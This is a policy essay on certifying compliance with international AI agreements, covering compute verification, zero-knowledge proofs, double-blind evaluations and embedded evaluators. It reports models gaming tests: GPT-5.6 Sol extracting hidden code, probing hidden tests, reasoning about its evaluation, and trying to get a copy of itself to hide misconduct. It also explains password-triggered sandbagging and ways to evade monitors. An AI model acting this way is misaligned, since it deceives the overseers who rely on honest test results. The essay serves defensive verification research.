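Ansari answers that physical attacks don't scale, since even a powerful state would find it uneconomic to open thousands of chips one by one. This helps, but perhaps less than it seems. Suppose a state has to defeat 32,000 chips to hide the forbidden run. One team defeating a chip every hour, day and night, would need more than three and a half years, but ten teams would need only about four and a half months. The real time per chip could be far longer, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies is likely to know it. A firmware flaw would be worse, because a state could exploit it on every chip at once.

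A more realistic aim is for tampering to leave evidence, as it does with the seals nuclear inspectors put on containers. Inspectors would visit at random, look for opened enclosures, and take some chips away to examine. The chips would count compute use continuously, which people cannot do, and the visits would discourage the state from tampering with them.

But on every visit, inspectors could see the power supply, the cooling and the guards, which attestation was supposed to hide. The state could limit this by moving the racks under inspection into a plain, sealed room with its own entrance. Attestation would still depend on a manufacturer that one of the two governments distrusts, so some researchers prefer to leave the AI chips untrusted and check their work from outside.

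## Can compute use be certified if neither side trusts the other's chips?

Even an untrusted chip has to send its results out of the machine through a cable, and inspectors can put a recorder on that cable. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from MIRI, Cankaya proposes a complete inspection system based on this idea. It would fit around existing AI chips, so nobody would have to wait for new ones. Cankaya wants it to be deployable in weeks or months and to cost less than 10 percent of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. These are design requirements, not forecasts. Nobody has built the whole system, and Cankaya published the draft partly so that specialists could find its flaws.

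The main alternative is to have the chips seal and sign their own work. *AViD Workshop 2026*, an account of a verification workshop, reports that this method in its present form is typically unsuitable for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory.

### One request from start to finish

In Cankaya's design, the inspected state divides its AI chips into pods of perhaps a few hundred. Each pod is closed off except for a cable, where a network tap copies passing traffic, such as a customer's question to a model.

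1. The question enters the pod through the cable and the answer leaves the same way. The tap copies both, along with everything else on the cable.
2. The tap hashes the traffic in small groups of packets. Its circuits are fixed and it makes no attempt to interpret the contents, which leaves very little for a hacker to attack.
3. The hashes leave on an optical fiber that splits in two, so the inspected state and the certifier receive the same ones. The state recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap sent nothing else.
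4. The state keeps the original traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which job.
5. At any later date, the certifier picks some hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link to a sealed room inside the data center.
6. The state supplies the original data for those hashes. Computers in the room check that the data match, run the same computation again and compare the results.
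7. The computers check the job against the agreed rules, such as whether it was training or inference. If they all reach the same verdict, a short answer in a pre-agreed format leaves the room.

The certifier receives hashes and a few answers, and the data never leave the building. The hashes are commitments, so the state cannot rewrite its records once it learns which ones the certifier has picked. The taps do not send timestamps, because someone could hide a message in the last digits. Instead, both sides record when each hash arrives.

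Cankaya assumes that the rival state collects the hashes. A neutral certifier could hold them and draw the samples instead, with little change to the equipment.

An audit can go wrong in three ways. If the state cannot produce the data behind a hash, it fails the audit outright. If the rerun gives a different result, the state may have lied about the job, or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the computers in the room give different answers, no answer leaves the room and the parties have to find out why.

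Rerunning an AI job exactly is hard because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost to rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. To repeat the original order, the certifier needs to know the model of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, how the state divided the job among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the state can log it as a single number. Cankaya has demonstrated exact reruns on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

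Training is also harder to record than inference. A large training run uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so either the closed area must cover the whole cluster or the taps must go on the much faster cables inside it. Cankaya lists whether optical splitters can handle those speeds as an open question, which is a problem for a certificate about training runs.

A cheater might try to bypass the tap by sending data out through radio signals or the power line. Cankaya thinks inspectors could realistically limit such channels to less than a few kilobits a second, but not eliminate them. At one kilobit a second, smuggling out a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years. But that rate is also about 60 tokens (word fragments) a second, enough for a secret model inside the pod to answer questions. The barrier would therefore be much better at stopping someone from stealing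 a newly trained model than from using one inside the pod.

### Equipment from both sides

Cankaya advises researchers to stop trying to make a processor that two rival states can both trust. Researchers have shown how to sabotage a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding circuits, and even an electron microscope would be nearly useless for finding the change. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control specialists have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

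Each state would instead trust only its own equipment. The sealed room contains at least three small computer clusters, one trusted by the inspected state, one by the relying state and one by a third party. All three receive the same data, and nothing leaves unless their outputs match. If the inspected state rigged its cluster to approve a forbidden run, the output would differ from that of the relying state's cluster. The same check stops the relying state from rigging its own cluster to slip a secret into the answer, because the inspected state's cluster would produce a different output. So each state is protected as long as its own cluster works properly.

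Both states need to inspect only simple parts that cannot compute, such as the one-way links and the splitters that copy light from one fiber into two. A basic splitter is two glass fibers fused together, and inspectors can check it under a microscope.

The color or timing of the light could still carry a hidden message. The inspected state's equipment therefore converts each outgoing signal to electricity and back to light, and sends it on at a random moment. A second splitter returns a copy to the relying state's cluster, which checks that nobody altered the answer on the way.

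Rerunning large AI jobs also requires fast processors that neither side can fully vet. Cankaya proposes having a small, simple computer send the job to the fast processor without revealing the result the inspected state claimed. A sabotaged processor then can't copy that result and has to do the computation to get the right answer.

This arrangement depends on the three clusters not sharing a flaw, so they need different hardware and software from separate suppliers. Any participant could also block an answer by making its cluster disagree. Each time it did so, it could send one bit of information to the outside, because the missing answer would serve as a signal. Cankaya proposes a quota for such faults, with an investigation if anyone exceeds it.

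In 2025, Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a mutually verified data center, which both states check closely enough to rely on its results. Like Cankaya's sealed room, it confines sensitive work to a place that both sides can watch. Cankaya's version requires less agreement because neither state has to accept the other's computers. The Oxford group allows a few years for the most sensitive work, which seems more realistic than weeks or months, at least until someone has built a prototype and let hostile engineers attack it.

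### Six ways to catch a violation

Network taps are one of six layers of verification in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. The paper divides the task into checking that declared work is what the state says it is and checking that there is no undeclared work at known or hidden data centers. In principle, each layer could do both checks alone if fully built.

| Layer | How it could expose a forbidden run | How ready it is |
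|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Unsolved technical problems, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips does not fit the declared work | Could fit existing chips, though the strongest versions need new hardware beside them |
| Analog sensors | Power use does not fit the declared work, or samples cannot be reproduced | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
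| Whistleblower programs | An employee reports it | Ready to introduce |
| Interviews with staff | Employees contradict one another | Simple, with precedents |
| National intelligence | Spies or intercepted messages reveal it | Already in use, but hard for a third party to check |

The paper concludes that states could probably circumvent the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. An agreement signed in the next year or so would therefore have to rely mainly on people.

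That works better when more people know about the violation. If 200 people knew about a forbidden run and each independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87 percent. With 20 people, it would be only 18 percent. AI systems that take over more of the research would reduce the number of people who need to know.

The six layers are also not fully independent. Taps and sensors would both need a secure cluster to analyze their data, so a state that corrupted the cluster could defeat both layers at once. A neutral certifier could make little use of the intelligence layer, because governments rarely explain how they know something. Intelligence agencies' findings would be more useful for deciding which site to inspect than for justifying a certificate.

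### How many checks are enough?

A certifier can check a small sample because a cheater cannot predict what it will contain. If a share p of the recorded work is illicit and the certifier checks n segments at random, the chance of missing all of it is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose 0.1 percent of the segments are illicit and the certifier checks 5,000. The chance that it finds no illicit segments is 0.999^5000, or about 0.7 percent. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data center, so 5,000 would work as well for a billion segments as for a million.

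The calculation assumes every rerun of an illicit segment exposes it. If half of the illicit segments still looked innocent after a rerun, the chance of missing all of them would rise to about 8 percent. The calculation also assumes the taps recorded all the work, since a run on undeclared chips would never be in the sample.

A certificate about a very large training run needs far fewer checks. In the earlier example, a run of 10^27 FLOP used about 3 percent of a million-chip state's yearly capacity. If the state kept its chips busy and disguised the run as other work, 150 random checks over the year would miss it less than 1 percent of the time. The state could finish the run in 12 days by using every chip at once, but any check of work from those days would expose the run.

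The condition for deterrence, which Cankaya takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell, is

chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

This assumes a covert adversary, one that wants to cheat but cares about not being found out. An open attacker can try every method until one works. A covert adversary has to stay hidden every time, so the inspectors need only one success. (It can rehearse on a secret copy of the equipment, as Cankaya points out, and attempt only the methods that worked reliably there.)

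With a 99.3 percent chance of detection, the penalty for being caught needs to be only slightly larger than the gain from cheating. At 50 percent, it has to be twice the gain. Rivals could easily threaten either penalty if the gain were modest, but a state that expected permanent dominance from a forbidden run might accept any punishment they could threaten.

How much a state loses by being caught also depends on when it is caught. If the certifier audits once a month and the run takes 12 days, the state could have its model before anyone read the report, and might then no longer have reason to fear its rivals' threats. For rivals to be able to respond during the run, hashes would have to arrive continuously and the certifier would have to audit every few days. Even then, a state that no longer minds being caught can disconnect the taps. Its rivals would know at once from the missing hashes,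 but that would not stop the run.

### Would simple totals do?

Cankaya argues that high-level totals, such as the computing behind a model or the share of chips used for training, are too weak to prevent covert AI development. The draft's sample agreement would require states to report every model, use only approved ones, and keep them away from banned purposes such as fraud or covert influence campaigns. Totals are almost no help in checking these requirements, so Cankaya wants evidence that can identify every pass through a model.

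This argument is convincing for rules about how states use AI, but certifying that no training run exceeded 10^27 FLOP requires much less, because the claim is about total compute. Meters and chip counts are cheaper than rerunning secret work, and they give inspectors fewer secrets to steal. They may be all the certifier needs for a small program, because a state with fewer than about 32,000 chips of the kind assumed earlier could not finish the forbidden run within a year, however it used them.

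But nobody would fear such a state. A state with a million chips could do enough computing in a year for about 32 forbidden runs. The certifier would have to establish that no single model received more than one thirty-second of that total. That requires a label for each job, and the labels are worthless unless someone reruns a sample of the jobs. Rerunning them requires the model's weights and the data that went into it.

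So a one-word certificate can depend on an enormous amount of secret evidence. For a fleet of 200,000 chips running a fairly small model, Cankaya assumes about 17 billion requests a day. The state would have to keep all of these requests, or be able to reproduce them, for as long as the certifier might ask about them. A spy would want that archive more than anything in the certificate, and the equipment that reads it could leak its contents.

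A state could reduce the amount of evidence by keeping most of its chips in pods of 500, though it would give up some flexibility. One pod would need about 64 years for the forbidden run, so the pods could do it only by working together and exchanging large model updates through the taps. The certifier could then watch the volume of traffic between pods and save its detailed checks for the few clusters big enough to train a frontier model. Newer training methods that require less communication would weaken this check, so negotiators would need to set the traffic limit low and revise it often.

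### Replacing the sealed room with a proof

The sealed room still puts the relying state's computers next to the inspected state's secrets. Cankaya's "plan B" is to replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they become practical.

These proofs rely on the fact that checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Most of the work in a language model consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a state claims that multiplying tables A and B gives C, and each has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation in the usual way takes 10^12 multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random list of numbers r and test whether

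A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only 3 × 10^8 multiplications, and if any number in C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. A zero-knowledge proof applies tests like this to numbers the checker never sees. The state commits to the model's weights and intermediate results, and the random numbers come from a hash of those commitments, so the state cannot choose convenient ones. Additional randomness hides the weights.

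The most prominent example is FlashProve, an open-source research prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic published it on 2 November 2026. The company developed it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion of them for each token.

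| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Speed of producing proofs, on one H100 | About 110 tokens a second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Time to check it | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |
| One-time preparation of the model | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Cost per GPU compared with ordinary use of the model | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load |

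Proving everything a data center does would therefore take roughly 72 extra chips for each one in use. Proving a sample is practical, because at these speeds one H100 could produce 5,000 proofs in about 13 hours, and checking them one after another on 24 threads would take about a day. Some earlier systems were much slower. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that one of them, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model.

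FlashProve has limits that matter for arms control, several of which Anthropic states. It handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations, and it works only on models that, like Maverick, activate only part of their network for each token. It hides the model's weights but not its architecture. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warned that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

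In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) adds that a FlashProve proof by default checks only the one token that follows the text. An optional setting checks every token in a reply, but less strictly. Solberg developed a competing system, but anyone can check these points in the published code.

Sable proves entire replies, including the random choices most chatbots make between possible words. Producing a proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. An auditor making 5,000 checks a day would reach that number on the fourth day.

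Both systems also prove the computations of a whole-number version of the model, because the rounding in ordinary AI arithmetic is awkward to prove. According to Solberg, FlashProve's version chose a different next token from the 16-bit model 6.8 percent of the time on one set of text and 9.4 percent on another. If a tap had recorded replies from the ordinary model, many accurate records would fail the check. The state would have to run the whole-number version for all its work, or the certifier would have to tolerate differences.

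In *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, the provider runs its model as usual and proves a random sample of the steps, each within a permitted rounding error. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass every time. Stricter settings need more samples and cost more. The default might catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it would be far too loose for an arms control agreement.

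None of these systems proves anything about training, which is what the certificate covers. A proof of inference could help indirectly by confirming that work recorded as inference was inference, but it wouldn't show which chips did the work or what else they were doing. Song states explicitly that the proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, not which processor carried it out. The certifier would still need taps and a count of the chips.

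Proofs of training are much less advanced. They must also cover the backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights, and the weight update itself. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an old image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take almost three years, and frontier language models are thousands of times larger. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of training a large language model with current techniques.

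Their own system avoids the problem by proving how well a finished model performs on tests that the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. The computing needed for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. That makes the method practical, but it also means the proof contains no information about how much computing went into the model.

Sampling might eventually make proofs of training feasible too. If proving a step took 1,000 times as much computation as performing it, proving one step in 100,000 would add only 1 percent to the computation for the run. The state would still need to commit to every step as it happened, and nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier run. For the next few years, the sealed room looks like the more practical way to check training, even though it requires guards and three sets of computers.

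### What to do about a mismatch

A failed check does not show what caused it. Cankaya's examples of possible causes are a secret violation, a cosmic ray that flips one bit in a chip's memory, and checking software that misjudges an unusual case. Excusing every mismatch as a malfunction would leave a cheater with little to fear, but treating every mismatch as a violation would soon make the agreement collapse.

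A certifier could tell technical faults from cheating by the number of mismatches, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one honest segment in 10,000 fails its rerun because of a technical fault. If the state had done nothing wrong, an audit of 5,000 segments would still produce at least one mismatch 39 percent of the time, and the average would be 0.5. If 0.1 percent of the segments were also illicit, the average would rise to 5.5.

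| Mismatches in 5,000 checks | Which explanation fits better |
|---|---|
| 1 | Honest state, about 13 times as likely to produce this result |
| 2 | Neither, the two are almost equally likely |
| 3 | Cheating state, about 9 times as likely |
| 5 | Cheating state, about 1,000 times as likely |

A single mismatch would therefore be mild evidence of honesty, since a state cheating on that scale would usually produce more. The agreement should base its response on the number and pattern of mismatches. The parties should also use joint tests to measure the normal fault rate before they sign. Otherwise a state could claim that its equipment had always been unreliable.

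Cankaya says the parties need an agreed series of steps, each disclosing more than the last, ending with a finding of whether error or malice caused the mismatch. The draft leaves the steps to others because they are partly political. A sensible first step would be to rerun the segment on all three clusters, in case one was faulty. The certifier could then check the segments before and after it in the same job. A flipped bit would usually spoil one segment, while a disguised training run would leave a long series of segments that did not match their labels. The state would have to show its records to human inspectors only if the certifier found such a series.

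A state might try to hide a forbidden run among the ordinary faults. To stay near the assumed fault rate, it could disguise only about one segment in 10,000. A state with a million chips could hide about 900,000 chip-hours a year this way, enough for a run of roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1/300 the size of the forbidden one.

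## Can a model's capability level be certified without handing over the model?

Records of computing power show how much computing a state has used on a model, but not what the model can do, so a certifier has to test it. The state will not want to hand over the weights, the numbers that store everything a model has learned, because anyone who copied them would have the model. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that developers may even restrict access to the weights to some of their own staff, partly for national security reasons. The certifier also has to keep its test questions secret, because a state that saw them in advance could train its model to fail them.

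A test that keeps both the model and the test questions secret is called a double-blind evaluation. It was developed mainly out of concern that companies' models would score too well because they had already seen the questions. A state under inspection would instead want a low score.

### A private test, step by step

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) describes how two organizations can run such a test inside a secure enclave. The version below adapts that procedure to an agreement between states. It adds a commitment to the weights and a requirement that the test output only a capability level.

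1. The inspected state gives the certifier a commitment to the model's weights.
2. It also supplies a mock model that accepts the same inputs as the real one but contains nothing secret. The certifier uses the mock to write its questions and a grading program.
3. One side starts an enclave running software that both have read. Each side asks for an attestation and checks that the enclave is running that software.
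4. The state uploads the weights and the program that runs them. The certifier uploads the questions and the grader.
5. Each side reads the other's code and approves it. Either may black out secret lines.
6. The enclave confirms that the weights match the commitment, runs the test, and signs a message containing the level, the date and the fingerprint of the weights.
7. The enclave shuts down and erases everything else.

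The certifier can approve the blacked-out lines without reading them if the enclave checks that they use only operations from an agreed list, none of which can send data outside. Trask and colleagues reason that even a secret program consists of elementary public operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, so the enclave can check them against the list. The certifier then knows that the hidden code can't leak the certifier's questions, although it doesn't know what the code does.

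Both sides also have to trust the hardware. Trask and colleagues write that the enclave protects its users unless the machine's owner and the chip's maker collude. Two rival states would struggle to find a chipmaker they both trusted. They could instead use the sealed room that Cankaya proposed for checking compute records, run the test on each of its three computer clusters, and release the capability level only if all three results matched.

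Whoever hosts the enclave can switch it off, so a state that expected a bad result could end the test early and blame a fault. Similarly, any company in the voluntary assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* could withdraw partway through for any reason. An agreement between rival states should specify that an interrupted test earns no certificate and must be repeated within days.

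### What has been tried

OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has helped run the main trials. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes the first, a 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) that used a public model and public questions in place of secret ones. In 2026 Google DeepMind let outsiders test a model whose weights were secret, as *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on 27 August.

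| | 2024 rehearsal | 2026 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2, a small public model from 2019 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model |
| Questions | Five rows from a public biology dataset | Unreleased prompts from two organizations |
| Hardware | Nvidia H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud | Nvidia H100 enclave on Google's cloud |
| Testers | UK AI Safety Institute | AVERI, a research institute for AI auditing, then Singapore's AI Safety Institute |
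| Reported outcome | 28 minutes 3 seconds from start to finish | Tests completed, with no scores in the paper |

Five questions can't establish a capability level. If a model answers half of all possible questions correctly, the standard error of its score on n of them is √(0.25/n). That is 22 percentage points for five questions and 2.5 points for 400. The rehearsal was meant to test the procedure. The participants spent most of it agreeing on what to run, and the remaining 1 minute 11 seconds moving the data and running the test.

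Both teams cite a computing overhead of less than 5 percent for the enclave, a tiny fraction of what FlashProve's proofs add. Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review were the main burden in 2026.

AVERI used prompts that no model had ever processed, drawn from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could not see the prompts or the responses, and that the testers could not see the weights.

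However, the pilot relied on Google in ways that a rival state would reject. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its own services signed and verified the attestation report. Protection against collusion between the machine's owner and the chipmaker is much weaker when the owner is also the party under test. Google's engineers also found it too difficult to run the model using only open-source components, so AVERI could not inspect all the code. Trask and colleagues disclose both problems, and AVERI accepted the arrangement, which seems reasonable for a voluntary trial with a cooperative company.

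The pilot also released much more than a capability level, because AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and graded them. If a model might help design a weapon, its answers could themselves be dangerous. Releasing only the level would require an automatic grader inside the enclave, and nobody outside could see when it made a mistake.

Google has not published the model's size, but the machine had one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. If all the weights were on that chip at one byte each, the model had at most about 80 billion parameters. A model with two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 such chips, with encrypted links between them. Trask and colleagues say their next step is larger clusters. The 2024 team warned that timing patterns between the chips could leak information about the model.

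*Attestable Audits* (2025) also proposes running audits on trusted hardware, so that auditors and users can check that a model complies without seeing its weights. According to the paper, the method still depends on the hardware's makers.

### Matching the tested model to the one in use

A state could submit a weak model for the test and use a stronger one everywhere else. The fingerprint on the certificate prevents this only if someone compares it with the models the state is running.

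This is already possible for public services. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. Anyone can check the machine's attestation against that policy. A secret government program has no public users, but Cankaya's sealed room could check the model instead. The room has to load a model's weights to rerun recorded work, so it could also hash them and check the hash against the list of tested models.

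Developers adjust their models constantly, and every adjustment changes the hash. The certifier would have to test every version or allow some further training before a new test. If the agreement allowed up to 1 percent of the original training compute, a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP could receive another 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which might still be enough to teach it a dangerous specialty.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the verification processors discussed earlier could prove that certain automatic tests ran at regular intervals during training. A certifier could then see a model approaching the threshold before its training finished. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a correct audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and proposes that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions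 fail. A capability certificate could lapse whenever a check in the sealed room found weights that were not on the list.

### Why a sound computation can give the wrong level

A test can prove that a model has an ability, but it can't easily prove that the model lacks one. A model may fail because the task is beyond it, or because the testers prompted it poorly or gave it too little time. The reliability of a "below level L" certificate therefore depends on the quality of elicitation, the process of drawing out a model's full ability.

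Outside testers often have little time to evaluate a model. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. METR stated that this work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

Safeguards can also hide an ability. The AILuminate prompts test whether a model will produce harmful material, so a refusal counts in its favor. A rival state wants to know whether the model could produce that material with its safeguards removed, because the owner can remove them. The certifier therefore needs a version of the model without safeguards.

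A model may do far better with tools that let it run code, search for information and correct its mistakes. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots, asking a question as a user would. An enclave makes it harder to test a model with tools, because the enclave's software has to block outside connections. The certifier would have to put copies of any tools and websites the model needs inside the enclave.

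A state could also train its model to underperform. Suppose the limit is 50 percent of the test questions and the model could answer 70 percent. Failing two of every seven questions it could answer would bring its score down to the limit and look like ordinary weakness. Keeping the questions secret stops the state from training the model to fail those specific questions, but the state could still train it to fail all advanced biology questions unless the prompt contained a password. To check for this, the certifier could train a copy inside the enclave on a few correct answers. If the score jumped, the model probably had the skill already.

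The model might do this without instruction from its owner if it recognized the test. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it saw the model reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI also told METR of incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misconduct. METR (2026) was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught this behavior. It would worry more about a later model that showed less of it, since that model might have learned to avoid detection, and it thought an ordinary pre-release test could not settle the question.

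The state may also leave its best model out of the test, and that model may be far more capable than the ones tested. The Indian Express reports that employees who used Anthropic's most capable unreleased model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These are informal estimates, and people are often poor judges of their own productivity. But the released models gave outsiders a misleading picture. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at those models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace.

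A private test can't detect a model that nobody submits, but compute records can show the training run that produced it. The weights from any large run in those records should be on the list of tested models. A certifier of capability levels would therefore still need the chip counts and activity logs required to verify a limit on computing.

### Three readings of one model

METR's June test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a capability measurement can depend on the scoring rule. METR measures a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

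GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work with code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR's result depended on how it counted these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
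|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose an agreement had set the threshold at 60 hours. Under the first rule, the model would pass, with even the top of the interval below the limit. Under the second, the estimate would be over the limit, but an honest certifier could not say whether the model was, because the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five working years. Under the third, the model would fail. The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest. If time horizons doubled every four months, that gap would equal about 18 months of progress.

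None of the rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if it had found no shortcut. Counting it as success overstates the model's skill at the intended task, although a rival might reasonably fear a system that good at finding flaws in software.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, based on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. That conclusion may well have been correct, but it was an expert judgment that relied partly on the developer's evidence, and a sealed machine could not have made it.

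The sealed machine would also have hidden the problem. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, so METR could examine how the model had reached its results. If the enclave had released only a level, the certifier would have received one of the three answers without knowing that the other two existed. At a minimum, the output should include a warning when an automatic monitor suspects cheating. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave would halt if a model tampered with the test software, because the software's hash would no longer match. But a model that exploits a bug in the test, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, may leave that software unchanged.

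Measurement is probably getting worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a METR update on public models, reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure. A test whose longest tasks take a day can't reliably distinguish a model with a one-week horizon from one with a seven-week horizon. Negotiators should therefore choose a threshold that leaves the certifier plenty of harder tasks, and replace the test before models can complete its hardest tasks.

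### Evaluators inside the laboratory

Evaluators who work inside a laboratory can look for what a sealed test misses. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan to slow the pace of AI development. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company compares them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect.

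They have started work. By 15 October, six METR employees had offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, as Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents or its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public without revealing what they contain. (METR's eleven-week study of how fast Anthropic's research was moving was a separate project, according to McCandlish's post in ETV Bharat.)

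Other evaluators working with Anthropic have weaker terms. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the lowest of three access tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. METR itself worked under stricter conditions for another review that month. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though it made no redactions.

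OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Amodei's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of employee-level access. They are short pilots, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

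Brundage and colleagues offer four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for comparing such arrangements by how much auditors take on trust. At the lowest level, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company.

| Arrangement | What the evaluator sees | What stays closed or uncertain | Status |
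|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind test | The model's answers, or only a level if a program grades them | Weights, secret code and all other models | Piloted in 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, and staff who are encouraged to share information | Customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Under way by October 2026 |
| OpenAI's pilots | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Slack and many of the staff | Agreements signed in November 2026 |
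| AAL-1 | Mostly information the company provides | Much of the wider organization | Best existing practice in January 2026 |
| AAL-2 | More internal information, enough to assess risks across the company | Some claims still rest on the company's word | Near-term goal for leading companies |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Enough, at AAL-4, to rule out significant deception | Methods still need research | Not yet feasible |

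A certificate between rival states would need something close to AAL-4, because the relying state's main fear is that the inspected state is deceiving everyone. An embedded team could provide much of that assurance, since its members might hear about a model that nobody had submitted, or notice that a test score didn't fit what researchers were using the model for.

But the auditors would also learn much that a saboteur could use, including how the systems work, who runs them and how the building is guarded. Brundage and colleagues would limit this by letting only some auditors read certain material, on the premises and under strict secrecy agreements. They also suggest having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to share. Anthropic is already cautious with METR, whose team works under binding agreements and is kept separate even from METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects.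 Anthropic still usually withholds its model architecture from the team because evaluators may also work for other companies.

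## Who could be trusted to issue the certificate?

The inspected state has to trust the certifier with its secrets, and the state relying on the certificate has to trust that it is accurate. Few institutions have ever had both kinds of trust from two rival great powers.

### What the job requires

A certifier would need:

- independence from both states, including in its money, staff and equipment
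- enough technical skill to notice a falsified record or a model that fails tests on purpose
- access to chips, records and models without asking permission each time
- the ability to keep secrets from intelligence agencies
- a record of reporting things that powerful governments or companies did not want to hear
- acceptance by both states before anyone knows the answer

A certifier needs skill, independence, access and the ability to keep secrets, but these conflict. The most skilled people mostly work for the companies under inspection, so hiring them makes the certifier somewhat less independent. Giving the certifier more access also means it holds more secrets that could leak.

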